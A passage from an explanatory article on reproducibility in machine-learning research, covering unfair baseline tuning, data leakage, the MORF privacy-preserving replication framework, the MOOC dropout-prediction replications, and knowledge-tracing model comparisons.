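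The error made the test harder for all the models, which fits Hardt's explanation of why rankings can stay the same when scores change. Nobody retrained the models, so the result covers only new test photographs. The ImageNot experiment trained the same designs from scratch on different images, so it is better evidence that the ranking stays the same when the training data changes.

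## Unequal tuning, weak baselines and data leakage

A comparison can give the same winner on every rerun and still be wrong, because each rerun repeats any unfair advantage one model had. If one model was carefully tuned and the other was not, running both with more random seeds only measures the unfair gap more precisely.

Shared code doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because it may differ from the paper without anyone noticing. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) gives the example of word2vec, a popular 2013 program that turns words into lists of numbers. Six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the program follows different steps from the paper that describes it.

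### Tuning only the new model

Researchers often tune their own model carefully and leave the baseline with poor settings. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey of two leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, which found that researchers had tuned around 45% of hyperparameters by hand. Researchers often don't record manual tuning, so readers can't tell how much effort each model received.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared models that were each given the same effort. The usual baseline for predicting the next word of a text was then the LSTM, a network design from 1997. Papers from 2016 had reported better scores for two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design produced by an automatic search. Melis and colleagues trained all three in one set-up and tuned each with the same program, using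 about 1,500 trials for one version of the LSTM.

The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. A perplexity of 60 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. All the models have between 24 and 28 million weights.

| Design | Earlier published score | Score after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
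| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Its lead over NAS is 1.4, and Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 too large to be random variation. The newer designs improved less, probably because their inventors had already tuned them well. Hyperparameters do not explain the whole change, since the team also gave the three designs much the same extras, such as several kinds of dropout. But rerunning the 2016 programs with their original settings would have shown the newer designs ahead again. The team found the weakness only because it retuned all three designs on the same data.

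In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. They tried 100 random settings for each of seven versions on four image collections, then retrained each version 50 times with its best settings and different seeds. They concluded that most versions reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats a version from the original 2014 paper. This is somewhat generous to the old version, because in their own results a newer version, WGAN, has a better average on all four collections, though only slightly on one and by wide margins on two.

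Similar findings followed in other areas. In 2020, Musgrave and colleagues retested methods for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together, and found that several years of reported advances were marginal improvements at best. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in one code base. Most of the changes made no meaningful improvement, and most of those that helped were either minor or had originally been developed in that code base.

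A more recent test concerns optimizers, the rules for changing a model's weights at each training step. Most makers of language models have used one called AdamW, although many papers claim that a newer optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

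They first showed that the usual baseline was weak. Several earlier papers had trained AdamW with a learning rate taken from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the advantages claimed for rival optimizers.

Wen and colleagues then changed one hyperparameter at a time for each optimizer, kept any value that clearly reduced the error, and continued until nothing helped. They measured speed by how much text each optimizer needed to reach the same error. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion weights the speedup shrank to about 1.1 times. On ten standard tests, a model of that size averaged 67.15% after training with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon, one of the fastest newer optimizers. Soap, whose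 inventors were among the few who had run a separate hyperparameter search for AdamW, came closest to its published speedup of 1.4 times.

Giving every optimizer identical settings would also have been unfair, because the hyperparameter weight decay worked best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer but at about 0.1 for AdamW.

A fault in the training program can also undermine careful tuning. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate and reported that Sophia was twice as fast. But their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which makes AdamW need a much lower learning rate than usual. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia in models with fewer than half a billion weights. A second team that reused the original program would have reproduced the fault even if it repeated the tuning correctly.

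### Copied scores and copied settings

Some researchers take the baseline's score from an earlier paper, which Lones warns against. Rerunning their code then reproduces only the new method's score, so a second team has to run the baseline separately. Gundersen and colleagues note that some authors have used old scores to claim a larger improvement than they could show against the best current methods.

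Copying a baseline's settings from another dataset can distort a comparison just as much, though it looks more careful. Melis and colleagues measured the effect on WikiText-2, a collection about twice the size of the Penn Treebank. An LSTM reached a perplexity of 76.3 with the settings they had found for the Penn Treebank, and 65.9 after they tuned it for WikiText-2. The RHN, also tuned for WikiText-2, reached 75.6. The copied settings would therefore have put the LSTM narrowly behind the RHN, which it beat by almost ten points when tuned.

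In this case, a rerun includes the baseline and reproduces its poor score exactly, so it does not reveal the problem. A reader may still notice it if the paper states where the baseline's settings came from. A reproduction can correct the problem by retuning the baseline on the data in question.

### Leaving out simple methods

Recommender systems predict which films, products or articles a person will choose next. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for this task. They classed seven as reproducible, mainly meaning that they could get working code and at least one of the paper's data sets. They repeated these seven comparisons with the original data and evaluation methods, and added simple, tuned baselines, such as recommending items that similar users had chosen.

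The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model, which scores items by a weighted sum. The team's later paper, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), extended the work to 26 papers and a wider range of older methods. Twelve of the papers were reproducible in the same sense, and older methods could outperform 11 of the 12 networks. The twelfth was clearly better on only one of its data sets.

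Successfully rerunning a paper's experiments can prove little about whether its method outperforms simpler ones. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reproduced the results for CMN, a recommendation network from 2018, on all three of its data sets. But on one of them, Epinions, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for CMN. The original paper had not included this baseline. On the other two data sets, at least two simple personalized methods beat CMN on nearly every measure.

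A weak baseline can mislead later researchers who do everything else correctly. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that many papers treat a network called NCF as a strong competitor, although simpler and older methods often perform as well. A new network may therefore beat NCF in a fair test and still be no better than those methods. Even a flawless repeat of the published comparison would not reveal this, so a second team has to add models it left out.

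Omitting a simple baseline also matters when the complex model is better. Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur (2019) imagine a simple model that is 95% accurate and a very complex one that is 97% accurate in *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning*, a semi-humorous list of bad practices. If a paper reports only the second figure, readers can't tell that the extra complexity added just two percentage points.

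### What counts as a fair tuning budget

Replication studies can also be unfair. A team that doubts a new method may tune the older methods more thoroughly, and the new method then loses because it was tuned less, just as the baseline did in the original study.

This objection seems to fit the recommender studies. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues gave each baseline 35 search trials in the first study and 50 in the second but, with one exception, ran no search for the networks and used the settings that the networks' inventors had reported as best for the same data. Using those settings is a reasonable answer to the objection, because the inventors had every reason to find good ones. It is less convincing for three of the 12 papers in the second study, where the team could not exactly match the published numbers and the networks may have performed below their best.

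A useful check on a repeat study is whether the new method scores at least as well as it did in its own paper. In the study by Melis and colleagues, both newer designs did so on the Penn Treebank. On a third data set, Enwik8, the RHN did worse than its inventors had reported (1.30 against 1.27, where lower is better). Melis and colleagues think this is probably because they trained for only about a tenth as long, so their Enwik8 results are weak evidence against the RHN.

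Wen and colleagues started the search for each optimizer near the settings its inventors had recommended, which made poor tuning of the new methods less likely. A full search would have taken too much compute for the models with 1.2 billion weights, so they predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked these predictions against a full search only for AdamW. The predictions may have suited AdamW better than its rivals, so the figure of 1.1 is less certain than the figure of 1.4.

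Careful teams can also disagree. Semenov and colleagues and Wen and colleagues compared many of the same optimizers at about the same time. Semenov's team found that one called Mars beat Muon, while Wen's team found the opposite. Wen's team attributes most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each change to its weights. Semenov's most thorough tests used much smaller batches, which probably suit Mars.

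"Equal tuning" can mean an equal number of trials or an equal amount of computing time, and the two can allow very different amounts of tuning. In one of the recommender comparisons, a network called DMF took almost five days to train, while an older method that beat it on every measure took four minutes. Fifty trials would take about eight months for DMF and less than three and a half hours for the older method. With equal computing time, the older method would get about 1,800 trials for each DMF trial.

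Models with fewer hyperparameters also have an advantage, because a fixed number of trials covers two settings much better than ten. Lucic and colleagues accept this advantage, since people who use the models face the same difficulty tuning them. They recommend reporting the best score a researcher can expect at each tuning budget instead of a single best score. In their tests, a worse GAN with a large budget could beat a better one with a small budget.

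A fair tuning budget depends on the paper's claim. If the paper claims that a method is the better choice for people with limited resources, each method should get equal computing time. If it claims that the method performs better when all methods are fully tuned, each one should be tuned until further trials stop improving its results. In both cases, the search should include the inventors' recommended settings and cover ranges that suit each method, and the paper should report how much computation each search used.

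### Reporting the best of many attempts

Suppose models A and B are equally good. A team trains A with ten different seeds, reports the best run, and trains B once. Each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the best, so A appears to win 10/11 (91%) of the time. If the AUC scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.006, the best of ten runs will on average be about 0.009 above A's true level. With 100 runs, the expected excess is about 0.015, which is larger than many published improvements.

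When a high score is partly due to a lucky seed, rerunning with that seed reproduces it, but training with new seeds usually gives a score closer to the average. Melis and colleagues retrained their own best models with new seeds to check for this. The runs that the tuning program had selected were about one standard deviation better on the validation data than the average of the new runs, so luck had played a small part in the selection.

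Trying many versions of a model is a normal part of tuning, as long as researchers use the validation data to choose between them. The recommender studies found cases where researchers had used the test data instead. The code for a network called MCRec computed its accuracy measures on the test data after each pass through the training data, and reported the highest value of each. The reported scores could therefore come from different stages of training, and perhaps no single version of the model achieved them all. Running the published code reproduces these scores, so finding the problem requires reading the code, or repeating the experiment and choosing the stopping point with validation data.

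Researchers can also select the data sets they test on. The 12 reproducible recommender papers used 18 different data sets, usually without explaining the choice. If models A and B are equally good and a team tries five unrelated data sets, A has a 97% chance of coming out ahead on at least one. The team can then publish only that result. Rerunning the experiment will not reveal the data sets the team left out, and new seeds may not change the winner. A replication on data the original team did not choose is a much better test.

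### Data leakage

Minhas and colleagues describe a small programming error that can invalidate a cross-validation. The program creates one model and keeps training it, instead of creating a new model for each fold. From the second fold on, the model has already trained on the examples used to test it. It may have memorized their labels, and its average score comes out too high on every rerun.

This is one of many ways for data to leak. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, distinguish eight types in three groups:

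| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not separate | No test set | Scoring a model on the data it learned from |
| | Joint preparation | Creating artificial examples of a rare outcome before splitting the data |
| | Joint feature selection | Using all the data, including the test data, to decide which measurements the model receives |
| | Duplicates | The same record in the training and the test data |
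| The model uses information it should not have | Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| The test data do not match the claim | Temporal leakage | Predicting future events with a model trained on later data than the test data |
| | Dependence | Claiming to predict for new patients, but testing on other samples from the patients used in training |
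| | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

In education, some knowledge-tracing data has contained duplicate records, and cross-validation within a single run of a course can make models that predict student dropout look better than they are.

The first five types are faults in the program or the data, so a second team can find them by inspecting both and measure their effect by correcting them. The last three may be present even when the program runs as intended. To check for them, the team needs a different split, such as one that keeps all of a patient's samples together, or new data from the people the claim is about. Many researchers would call sampling bias a failure to generalize rather than leakage, so any count of affected papers depends partly on the definition of leakage.

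Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 papers affected by data leakage across 17 fields in the 2022 version of their study, and 294 in the journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023). Their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), reached 648 papers in 30 fields in its May 2024 update. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) still cite that figure in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*.

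The total combines 41 earlier reviews that used different methods. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 papers, almost a quarter. Some counts have also changed. The 2022 version counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, but the online list counts 16. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their 2022 count as a lower limit because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The list is strong evidence that leakage occurs in many fields, but it cannot show what share of all papers have leakage.

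Kapoor and Narayanan also measured how leakage changes the winner of a comparison. They searched for papers on predicting civil wars and found 12 with a separate test set and complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Only these four of the 12 papers contained leaks. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and two others incorrectly reused a data set that had already been filled in. The fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome.

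After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Kapoor and Narayanan call all four papers irreproducible, even though the code and data were available, because they define a finding as reproducible only if the analysis is also correct.

The leaks raised some scores more than others. A complex model can probably use subtle traces of the answer that logistic regression misses, so leakage can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

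None of the four errors was visible in the published text. Kapoor and Narayanan found them because the original researchers had shared their code and data. This counts against Raff and Farris's suggestion that withholding code can sometimes benefit science by making other researchers rebuild a method before they can use it. Rebuilding might have exposed the leaks eventually, but a second team could have filled in the missing values in the same wrong way.

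## Private student data and the replication of dropout models

Kapoor and Narayanan found the leaks in the civil-war papers because the original researchers had shared their data. Researchers who study students often have no right to share theirs. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act protects student records, and the Common Rule regulates research on people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation adds further limits. Gardner, Brooks and colleagues explain in *MORF* (2018) that many universities interpret such rules in ways that severely restrict access to MOOC data.

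Removing names from the data is not enough to protect students' privacy. Hutt, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled outputs, full data*, give the example of a forum post whose writer introduces himself as Ryan, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who works on learning analytics and loves ten-pin bowling. The other details would identify him even without his first name. A student's gender or race can also identify them if nobody else in the class shares it.

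Deleting more of the data protects students better but makes what remains less useful. If a MOOC provider removes all forum posts before sharing, nobody can use the shared data to test a claim about what students write. Without data on gender and race, researchers can't check whether a dropout model makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Some records also disappear over time. People in the European Union can ask organizations to delete their data, and Hutt and colleagues describe growing pressure on American companies to delete identifying information every year. A second team may therefore get permission to use a data set and find that part of it no longer exists.

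Because student data is private, many researchers use only the few courses they can get data from, often ones they teach. Gardner and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of prediction experiments on MOOCs used five or fewer courses. According to *Delving Deeper into MOOC Student Dropout Prediction* (2017), in most research on dropout prediction, models were trained and tested on the same MOOC.

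### Sending the code to the data

The MOOC Replication Framework (MORF), which began in 2017, let researchers run programs on student data that they could not see. By 2018 it held complete records from 209 sessions of 77 courses at the universities of Michigan and Pennsylvania, with almost a million active students and 1.7 million forum posts. (A session is one run of a course, with its own students.) An experiment on MORF had five steps:

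1. The researcher wrote a program to turn the raw records into inputs for a model, train the model and test it. Courses on the same platform store their data in the same publicly documented format, so the researcher could write the program without seeing MORF's data.
2. The researcher packed the program into a Docker container and submitted it with a short script, which specified, for example, whether to train one model per course or one for all courses.
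3. MORF ran the container on the data in a closed environment with restricted network access, so that the program could not send records out.
4. The researcher received only summary scores, namely AUC and seven other measures for each course or session.
5. MORF published the container, so that others could inspect the experiment, change it or run it again.

By default, MORF also trained a model on the earlier sessions of a course and tested it on the last one, which was a stricter test than most previous studies had used.

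### The original claim

The most detailed replication on MORF tested a result from *Temporal Models for Predicting Student Dropout in Massive Open Online Courses* (Fei and Yeung, 2015). That paper compared six models that predicted dropout from seven weekly counts of a student's activity, such as lecture videos viewed, quizzes attempted and forum posts written. In the replication, dropout meant showing no activity in the final week of the course.

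Fei and Yeung reported that an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, beat the other methods "by a large margin". A recurrent network reads a student's data week by week, carrying information forward, and an LSTM has extra parts that control what it keeps.

Gardner, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Experimental Design for MOOC Dropout Prediction*, chose this study partly because other researchers had cited it often. They also thought its evidence was thin. Comparing six models in each of five weeks makes 75 pairwise comparisons, all of them based on cross-validation within one course, and the paper gave no estimate of how much the scores might vary. (*Delving Deeper into MOOC Student Dropout Prediction* lists the study as using two courses, but Gardner and colleagues describe only one.)

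Fei and Yeung helped with the replication, but they no longer had their code. Their paper did not explain how they had chosen the hyperparameters, and it omitted some of the LSTM's settings, including the batch size. They had no record of these settings either. The replication also excluded input-output hidden Markov models (IOHMMs) because no open-source program for them could make the necessary predictions. The four remaining models were the LSTM, a simple recurrent network, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which separates two groups of cases with a boundary.

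The replication consisted of three experiments:

| Study | Courses | Models | Test | Kind of repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and Yeung | 1 | 6 | Cross-validation within the course | Original |
| Experiment 1 | 45 | 4 | Cross-validation within each course | Direct replication |
| Experiment 2 | 45 | The same 4 | Last session of each course | Conceptual replication |
| Experiment 3 | 45 | 36 versions each of the LSTM and the simple recurrent network | Last session of each course | Conceptual replication with new tuning |

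### Experiment 1: the original design on 45 courses

In the first experiment, Gardner and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could but used different data. The LSTM was one of the weakest models, with the lowest average score in weeks 4 and 5. Every model scored lower than in the original paper, especially later in the course.

Gardner and colleagues suspect that the original LSTM was overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental features of one course that do not recur in others. An LSTM can easily overfit because it is flexible, and the original had 2,261 weights, compared with 581 for the simple recurrent network. A team with a single course can also tune the settings to that course, whereas settings for 45 courses have to work reasonably well on all of them. The overfitting explanation is plausible, but nobody can check it because there is no record of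 how Fei and Yeung tuned their models.

Gardner and colleagues had to choose the LSTM's missing settings themselves, and they did no tuning in this experiment. The LSTM may have lost partly because their choices were poor.

The results do not show that the LSTM is clearly worse than the other models. In most cases the models' 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that only the very best and worst models could be told apart. But overlapping intervals are only a rough guide. All the models ran on the same 45 courses, so comparing them course by course would have been a more sensitive test.

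### Experiment 2: testing on a later session

The second experiment trained the same models on all sessions of a course except the last, then tested them on the last. It is a conceptual replication of the 2015 study, because it deliberately changes the test. It is arguably also a better test of the claim, since Fei and Yeung wanted to predict dropout in future courses and used cross-validation because they lacked the data for anything else.

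Cross-validation within a course makes predicting dropout too easy. Students in the test and training folds take the course at the same time, with the same videos, deadlines and interruptions. Suppose a public holiday falls in week 3 and nearly everyone is inactive. The model can learn from the training students that inactivity in week 3 means little, which helps it with the test students but not with the next session, when the holiday may fall in week 5. This is the kind of data leakage in which the test data do not match the claim, here a claim about future sessions.

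Gardner and colleagues could measure the effect because they ran the same models both ways. Cross-validation gave higher AUCs, usually by 0 to 0.05. Their upper limit for this difference rises from about 0.035 after the first week to more than 0.08 later in the course. In the original study, the LSTM's lead over the two next-best models never exceeded the limit for that week.

The direction of the effect is well supported, but its p-value (below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) probably overstates the certainty. Gardner and colleagues describe each combination of model and week as one observation, but four models and five weeks make only 20 combinations, for which the smallest possible p-value in their test is about 0.000002. They must therefore have also counted each course separately, and results from the same course are not independent.

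A bias that raises every model's score equally does not change which model scores highest, so cross-validation alone may not explain why the LSTM won in 2015. Experiment 1 also used cross-validation, and the LSTM did not win in that experiment.

That argument depends on which results belong to which experiment, and the published accounts are inconsistent on this. *Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability* (Gardner, Yang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports the same poor result for the LSTM in almost the same words, but attributes it to the test on a later session. In the 2019 paper, the main figure's caption and the text also differ on which panel shows which experiment. Neither version reports a large lead for the LSTM under either test. It is less certain that the LSTM came last in weeks 4 and 5 under the original design.

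### Experiment 3: 3,240 models

The third experiment gave the LSTM a better chance. Gardner and colleagues trained 36 versions of it and 36 versions of the simple recurrent network on each of the 45 courses, 3,240 models in all. The versions differed in size and in their use of three techniques that can reduce overfitting: dropout of network units, a penalty on large weights, and batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales the inputs during training so that video views, which can run into the hundreds, do not outweigh forum posts, which rarely pass five. All the models predicted student dropout after four weeks.

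Every LSTM that used batch normalization did better on average than every LSTM that did not. The best LSTM reached an average AUC of 0.726, and the best simple recurrent network reached 0.728. With a region of practical equivalence of 0.01, nearly all the LSTMs with batch normalization counted as equally good.

The simple network hardly needed tuning. It averaged 0.727 without it in Experiment 2, and many different settings gave practically the same score. A researcher who wants to predict dropout from these seven counts therefore gains nothing from the more complicated model.

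Gardner and colleagues take the improvement as further evidence that the original LSTM was overfitted. But the other two techniques also reduce overfitting, and they had little effect on the LSTM. The network may instead have trained badly because its inputs had very different ranges. The lost code would have shown whether Fei and Yeung avoided that problem in some other way.

The best models came close to the original paper's scores but did not match them. The team picked the best versions by their scores on the test sessions, so 0.726 and 0.728 are, if anything, slightly too high. The gap does not show that the original scores were wrong, because they came from a different course, which may have been easier to predict, and from an easier test.

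### What the dropout replication leaves open

None of the three experiments used data from the original course, so none is a reproduction. The team therefore could not tell whether the result changed because of the new courses or the new code and settings. The LSTM may have been the best model for the course in the 2015 study.

The replication also tested only one of the original paper's three definitions of dropout, and only models that used the original seven counts. An LSTM might do better with more detailed data, such as the order of a student's clicks. Within these limits, the evidence against the general claim is strong. An advantage that holds "by a large margin" should be visible in 45 courses, but it did not appear even after the LSTM was tuned as thoroughly as the simpler model.

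### Other findings tested on MORF

Hutt and colleagues describe a 2018 replication of another model comparison, a 2016 study in which Xing and colleagues used a single MOOC. The 2016 study found that stacked ensembles, which feed the predictions of several models into a further model, predicted dropout better than single models did. This finding failed to replicate in most cases on MORF's courses. A second finding, about adding each week's measurements to those of earlier weeks, replicated in only two of nine comparisons. According to Gardner and colleagues, several of the study's findings were significantly reversed.

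MORF's first version tested simpler claims of the form "if a student does this, they are likely to complete the course". In *Replicating 21 Findings on Student Success in Online Learning*, Andres, Baker and colleagues tested 21 published findings on one MOOC. Nine replicated and two showed the opposite effect. *Studying MOOC completion at scale using the MOOC replication framework* (Andres, Baker and colleagues, 2018) then tested 15 of these findings on 29 sessions of 17 University of Edinburgh courses, with more than half a million registered students. It had to leave out the other six because they needed survey answers that most courses had not collected.

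This time 12 of the 15 findings replicated when the team combined the evidence from all the sessions. Two came out reversed, and one had no clear result. The table shows six of the findings, with the number of sessions that gave each result:

| Published finding: students who complete the course... | Supported | Reversed | No significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| spend more time in the forums | 29 | 0 | 0 |
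| spend more time on assignments | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| write longer posts | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| start discussion threads less often | 0 | 27 | 2 |
| use more concrete words | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| use a wider variety of words | 2 | 13 | 14 |

A finding could count as replicated without holding in every course. Longer posts were linked to completion in only about half of the sessions, but the combined result was highly significant because there were so many students. The two findings that held everywhere are the least surprising. A student who leaves in week 2 has little time to spend on assignments, so students who finish nearly always spend more.

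The same problem may explain the most striking reversal. Yang and colleagues found that students who started many threads were more likely to leave, and interpreted frequent new threads as a sign of confusion. Andres and colleagues found the opposite in 27 of 29 sessions, and suggest that students start threads for many other reasons, such as sharing ideas or making contact with others. But Yang and colleagues used a survival model, which accounts for when each student leaves. The rule on MORF appears to compare how many threads students started over the whole course, and students who stay longer have more time to start them. If so, the MORF test is a conceptual replication with a less suitable measure, and both results could be correct.

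The finding about varied vocabulary came from a study that Baker, one of MORF's developers, co-wrote. Andres and colleagues suggest that students with a wide vocabulary may have been rambling about unrelated topics, but they did not test this explanation.

### Why few outsiders used MORF

MORF's source code was public, and researchers anywhere could apply to use its data, but every published project that used it involved someone with a connection to Pennsylvania or Michigan. Baker and Hutt's *MORF* (2025), a post-mortem by two of the framework's developers, says that it "routinely generated enthusiasm at conferences, and seldom generated any use" and describes four practical obstacles.

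Containers were the first difficulty. MORF's developers accepted Docker containers so that researchers could work in any programming language, but many researchers did not know how to make one. Later versions built the container automatically from a description and offered templates for common cases, but users still found the process confusing.

Researchers using MORF could not look at the data. They normally begin an analysis by opening the tables to see what they contain, which values are missing and which entries look odd. MORF instead gave them written descriptions, and later artificial data in the same format. Some users found this unacceptable, and others could not work out which parts of the very large collection were relevant to their question. Hidden data also make errors harder to find. A reader of a MORF study can check the code for leakage but can't search the records for duplicates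 or examine the students a model misclassified.

Error messages were another problem because they often include data that the program was processing when it failed. MORF therefore reported only a general type of error, such as "Runtime Error", without the cause. The team later offered to read the full messages and pass on whatever was safe, but researchers had to send an email and wait for an answer. New programs often contain several errors, each of which appears only after the previous one is fixed, so a task that usually takes an afternoon could require many rounds of emails.

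The last obstacle was that MORF released only standard measures by default, because a program that could return anything could return the whole database, perhaps in disguised form. Researchers who wanted other results had to write a new output function and get the team's approval, and some gave up at this point.

The developers had tested MORF only with their own team and close colleagues, who turned out to be more patient than outside users. Baker and Hutt also consider that better design might not have helped, because demand was weak. Researchers can download many other educational data sets in minutes, and most could choose a question that did not require MORF. Weak demand would be a particular problem for replication, since a team that wants to test an earlier claim about forum posts can't simply switch to another question.

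Michigan and Edinburgh have left MORF, and only Pennsylvania remains active, although the collection has grown to more than ten million students. The dropout replication's container is public, but rerunning it also requires data from the 45 courses, each with at least two sessions. Hutt and colleagues count only 27 such courses in Pennsylvania's data from 2012 to 2015, so at least 18 of the 45 must have come from Michigan. An outside team therefore probably can't repeat the experiment on the same data through MORF today.

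### SafeInsights

Baker and Hutt expected MORF to become part of SafeInsights, a much larger project with a similar approach. The US National Science Foundation awarded $90 million to OpenStax, Rice University's publisher of free textbooks, to build and lead the project, according to the university's *Rice’s OpenStax awarded $90M to lead first-of-its-kind NSF research hub*. EdSurge's *This $90M Education Research Project Is Banking on Data Privacy* (2024) describes the planned "data enclave", which would let researchers query a learning platform's data without direct access to it.

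MORF gathered course data on servers that its universities controlled. In SafeInsights, the data stay with the organization that collected them, such as a learning platform, and the researcher's code runs there. The organization approves each study, reviews the code and checks the results before releasing them. AI tools help researchers understand the data and write code, and help the organizations with their reviews, but people make every decision.

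This could remove some of MORF's obstacles. An AI assistant may help with the technical work that discouraged MORF's users, and a person who checks each result can approve more kinds of output than a fixed list allows. But researchers still can't see the raw data, and every human review takes time. Slow replies from MORF's staff were one reason its users struggled to correct their programs.

SafeInsights may also make selective reporting easier to detect. The Center for Open Science (COS) announced a registry in which researchers record their plans before they run a study. Plans can stay private at first but eventually become public. Readers could then learn about unpublished studies, including comparisons in which the researchers' favoured model performed worse.

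SafeInsights appeared to be accepting studies as of December 1, 2026. Its website had an invitation for researchers to start a study and a screen showing an approved study with downloadable results. The site had no launch date or list of completed research, so there is little evidence yet that outsiders find SafeInsights easier to use than MORF. The listed partners included Khan Academy and ASSISTments, the source of the ASSISTments2009 data, but not the University of Pennsylvania or a large MOOC provider, so it is unclear whether anyone can use SafeInsights to repeat the dropout studies.

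## Replications of knowledge-tracing comparisons

Knowledge-tracing comparisons are easier to repeat than comparisons of dropout-prediction models because some of the main knowledge-tracing data sets are public. Since 2015, several teams have used one of these, ASSISTments2009, to test whether neural networks predict students' next answers better than simple models do.

### The competing models

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson published in 1994, treats each skill separately. It assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill, and never forgets a mastered one. For each skill it has four parameters:

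- m, the probability that the student has already mastered the skill
- t, the probability of learning it from one question
- g, the probability of guessing right without mastery
- s, the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer despite mastery

The predicted chance of a right answer is

p = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g

After each answer, BKT revises m by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

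after a right answer: m′ = m(1 − s) / p

after a wrong answer: m′ = ms / (1 − p)

It then adds the chance that the student learned the skill from this question:

next m = m′ + (1 − m′)t

Suppose the estimated probability that a student has mastered a skill (m) starts at 0.20. The student has a 0.15 chance of learning the skill after each answer (t), a 0.20 chance of guessing correctly without it (g) and a 0.10 chance of answering wrongly despite having it (s). The first predicted chance of a right answer is 0.34. A right answer raises m to 0.60 and the next prediction to 0.62, while a wrong answer lowers them to 0.18 and 0.32. Three right answers in a row bring m to 0.98. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021), systems usually count a skill as mastered once m reaches 0.95.

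Performance factors analysis (PFA), from 2009, is a form of logistic regression. It counts a student's earlier right answers (c) and wrong answers (f) on the skill and predicts

p = σ(β + γc + ρf)

Here β is the easiness of the skill, γ and ρ are the weights of past successes and failures, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If a question involves several skills, PFA adds up their terms. With β = 0.2, γ = 0.3 and ρ = −0.1, a student with three right and two wrong answers, in any order, has a predicted probability of σ(0.9), or 0.71, of answering the next question correctly.

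Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) uses a recurrent network, usually an LSTM, to estimate a student's probability of success on every exercise or skill after each answer. *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) estimates that, for a course with 50 skills, DKT has about 250,000 weights, while Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) has 200 parameters.

The models also receive different information, which turned out to matter as much as their design:

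| Model | What it receives about the student |
|---|---|
| BKT | Earlier answers on the same skill, in order |
| PFA | The number of right and wrong answers on the same skill |
| DKT | Earlier answers on all skills, in order |

### The claim of 2015

Piech, Spencer and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, compared DKT with BKT on three data sets. They also included a very simple baseline, which predicts from how often students in general get each exercise right. These are the AUCs:

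| Data | Exercise averages | BKT | Best earlier result | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments2009 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Khan Academy, eighth-grade mathematics | 0.63 | 0.68 | – | 0.85 |
| Simulated students | 0.64 | 0.54 | – | 0.82 |

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* reported a 25% gain over the best earlier result on ASSISTments2009. DKT's lead of 0.17 to 0.28 is very large for this task, where later models have usually differed by a few hundredths.

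The last row of the table might have made readers suspicious of the baseline, since BKT did worse there than the exercise averages. Piech and colleagues had deliberately withheld the skill labels from all the models in this test. DKT can work without them, but BKT needs them to group answers by skill.

### The repeat studies of 2016

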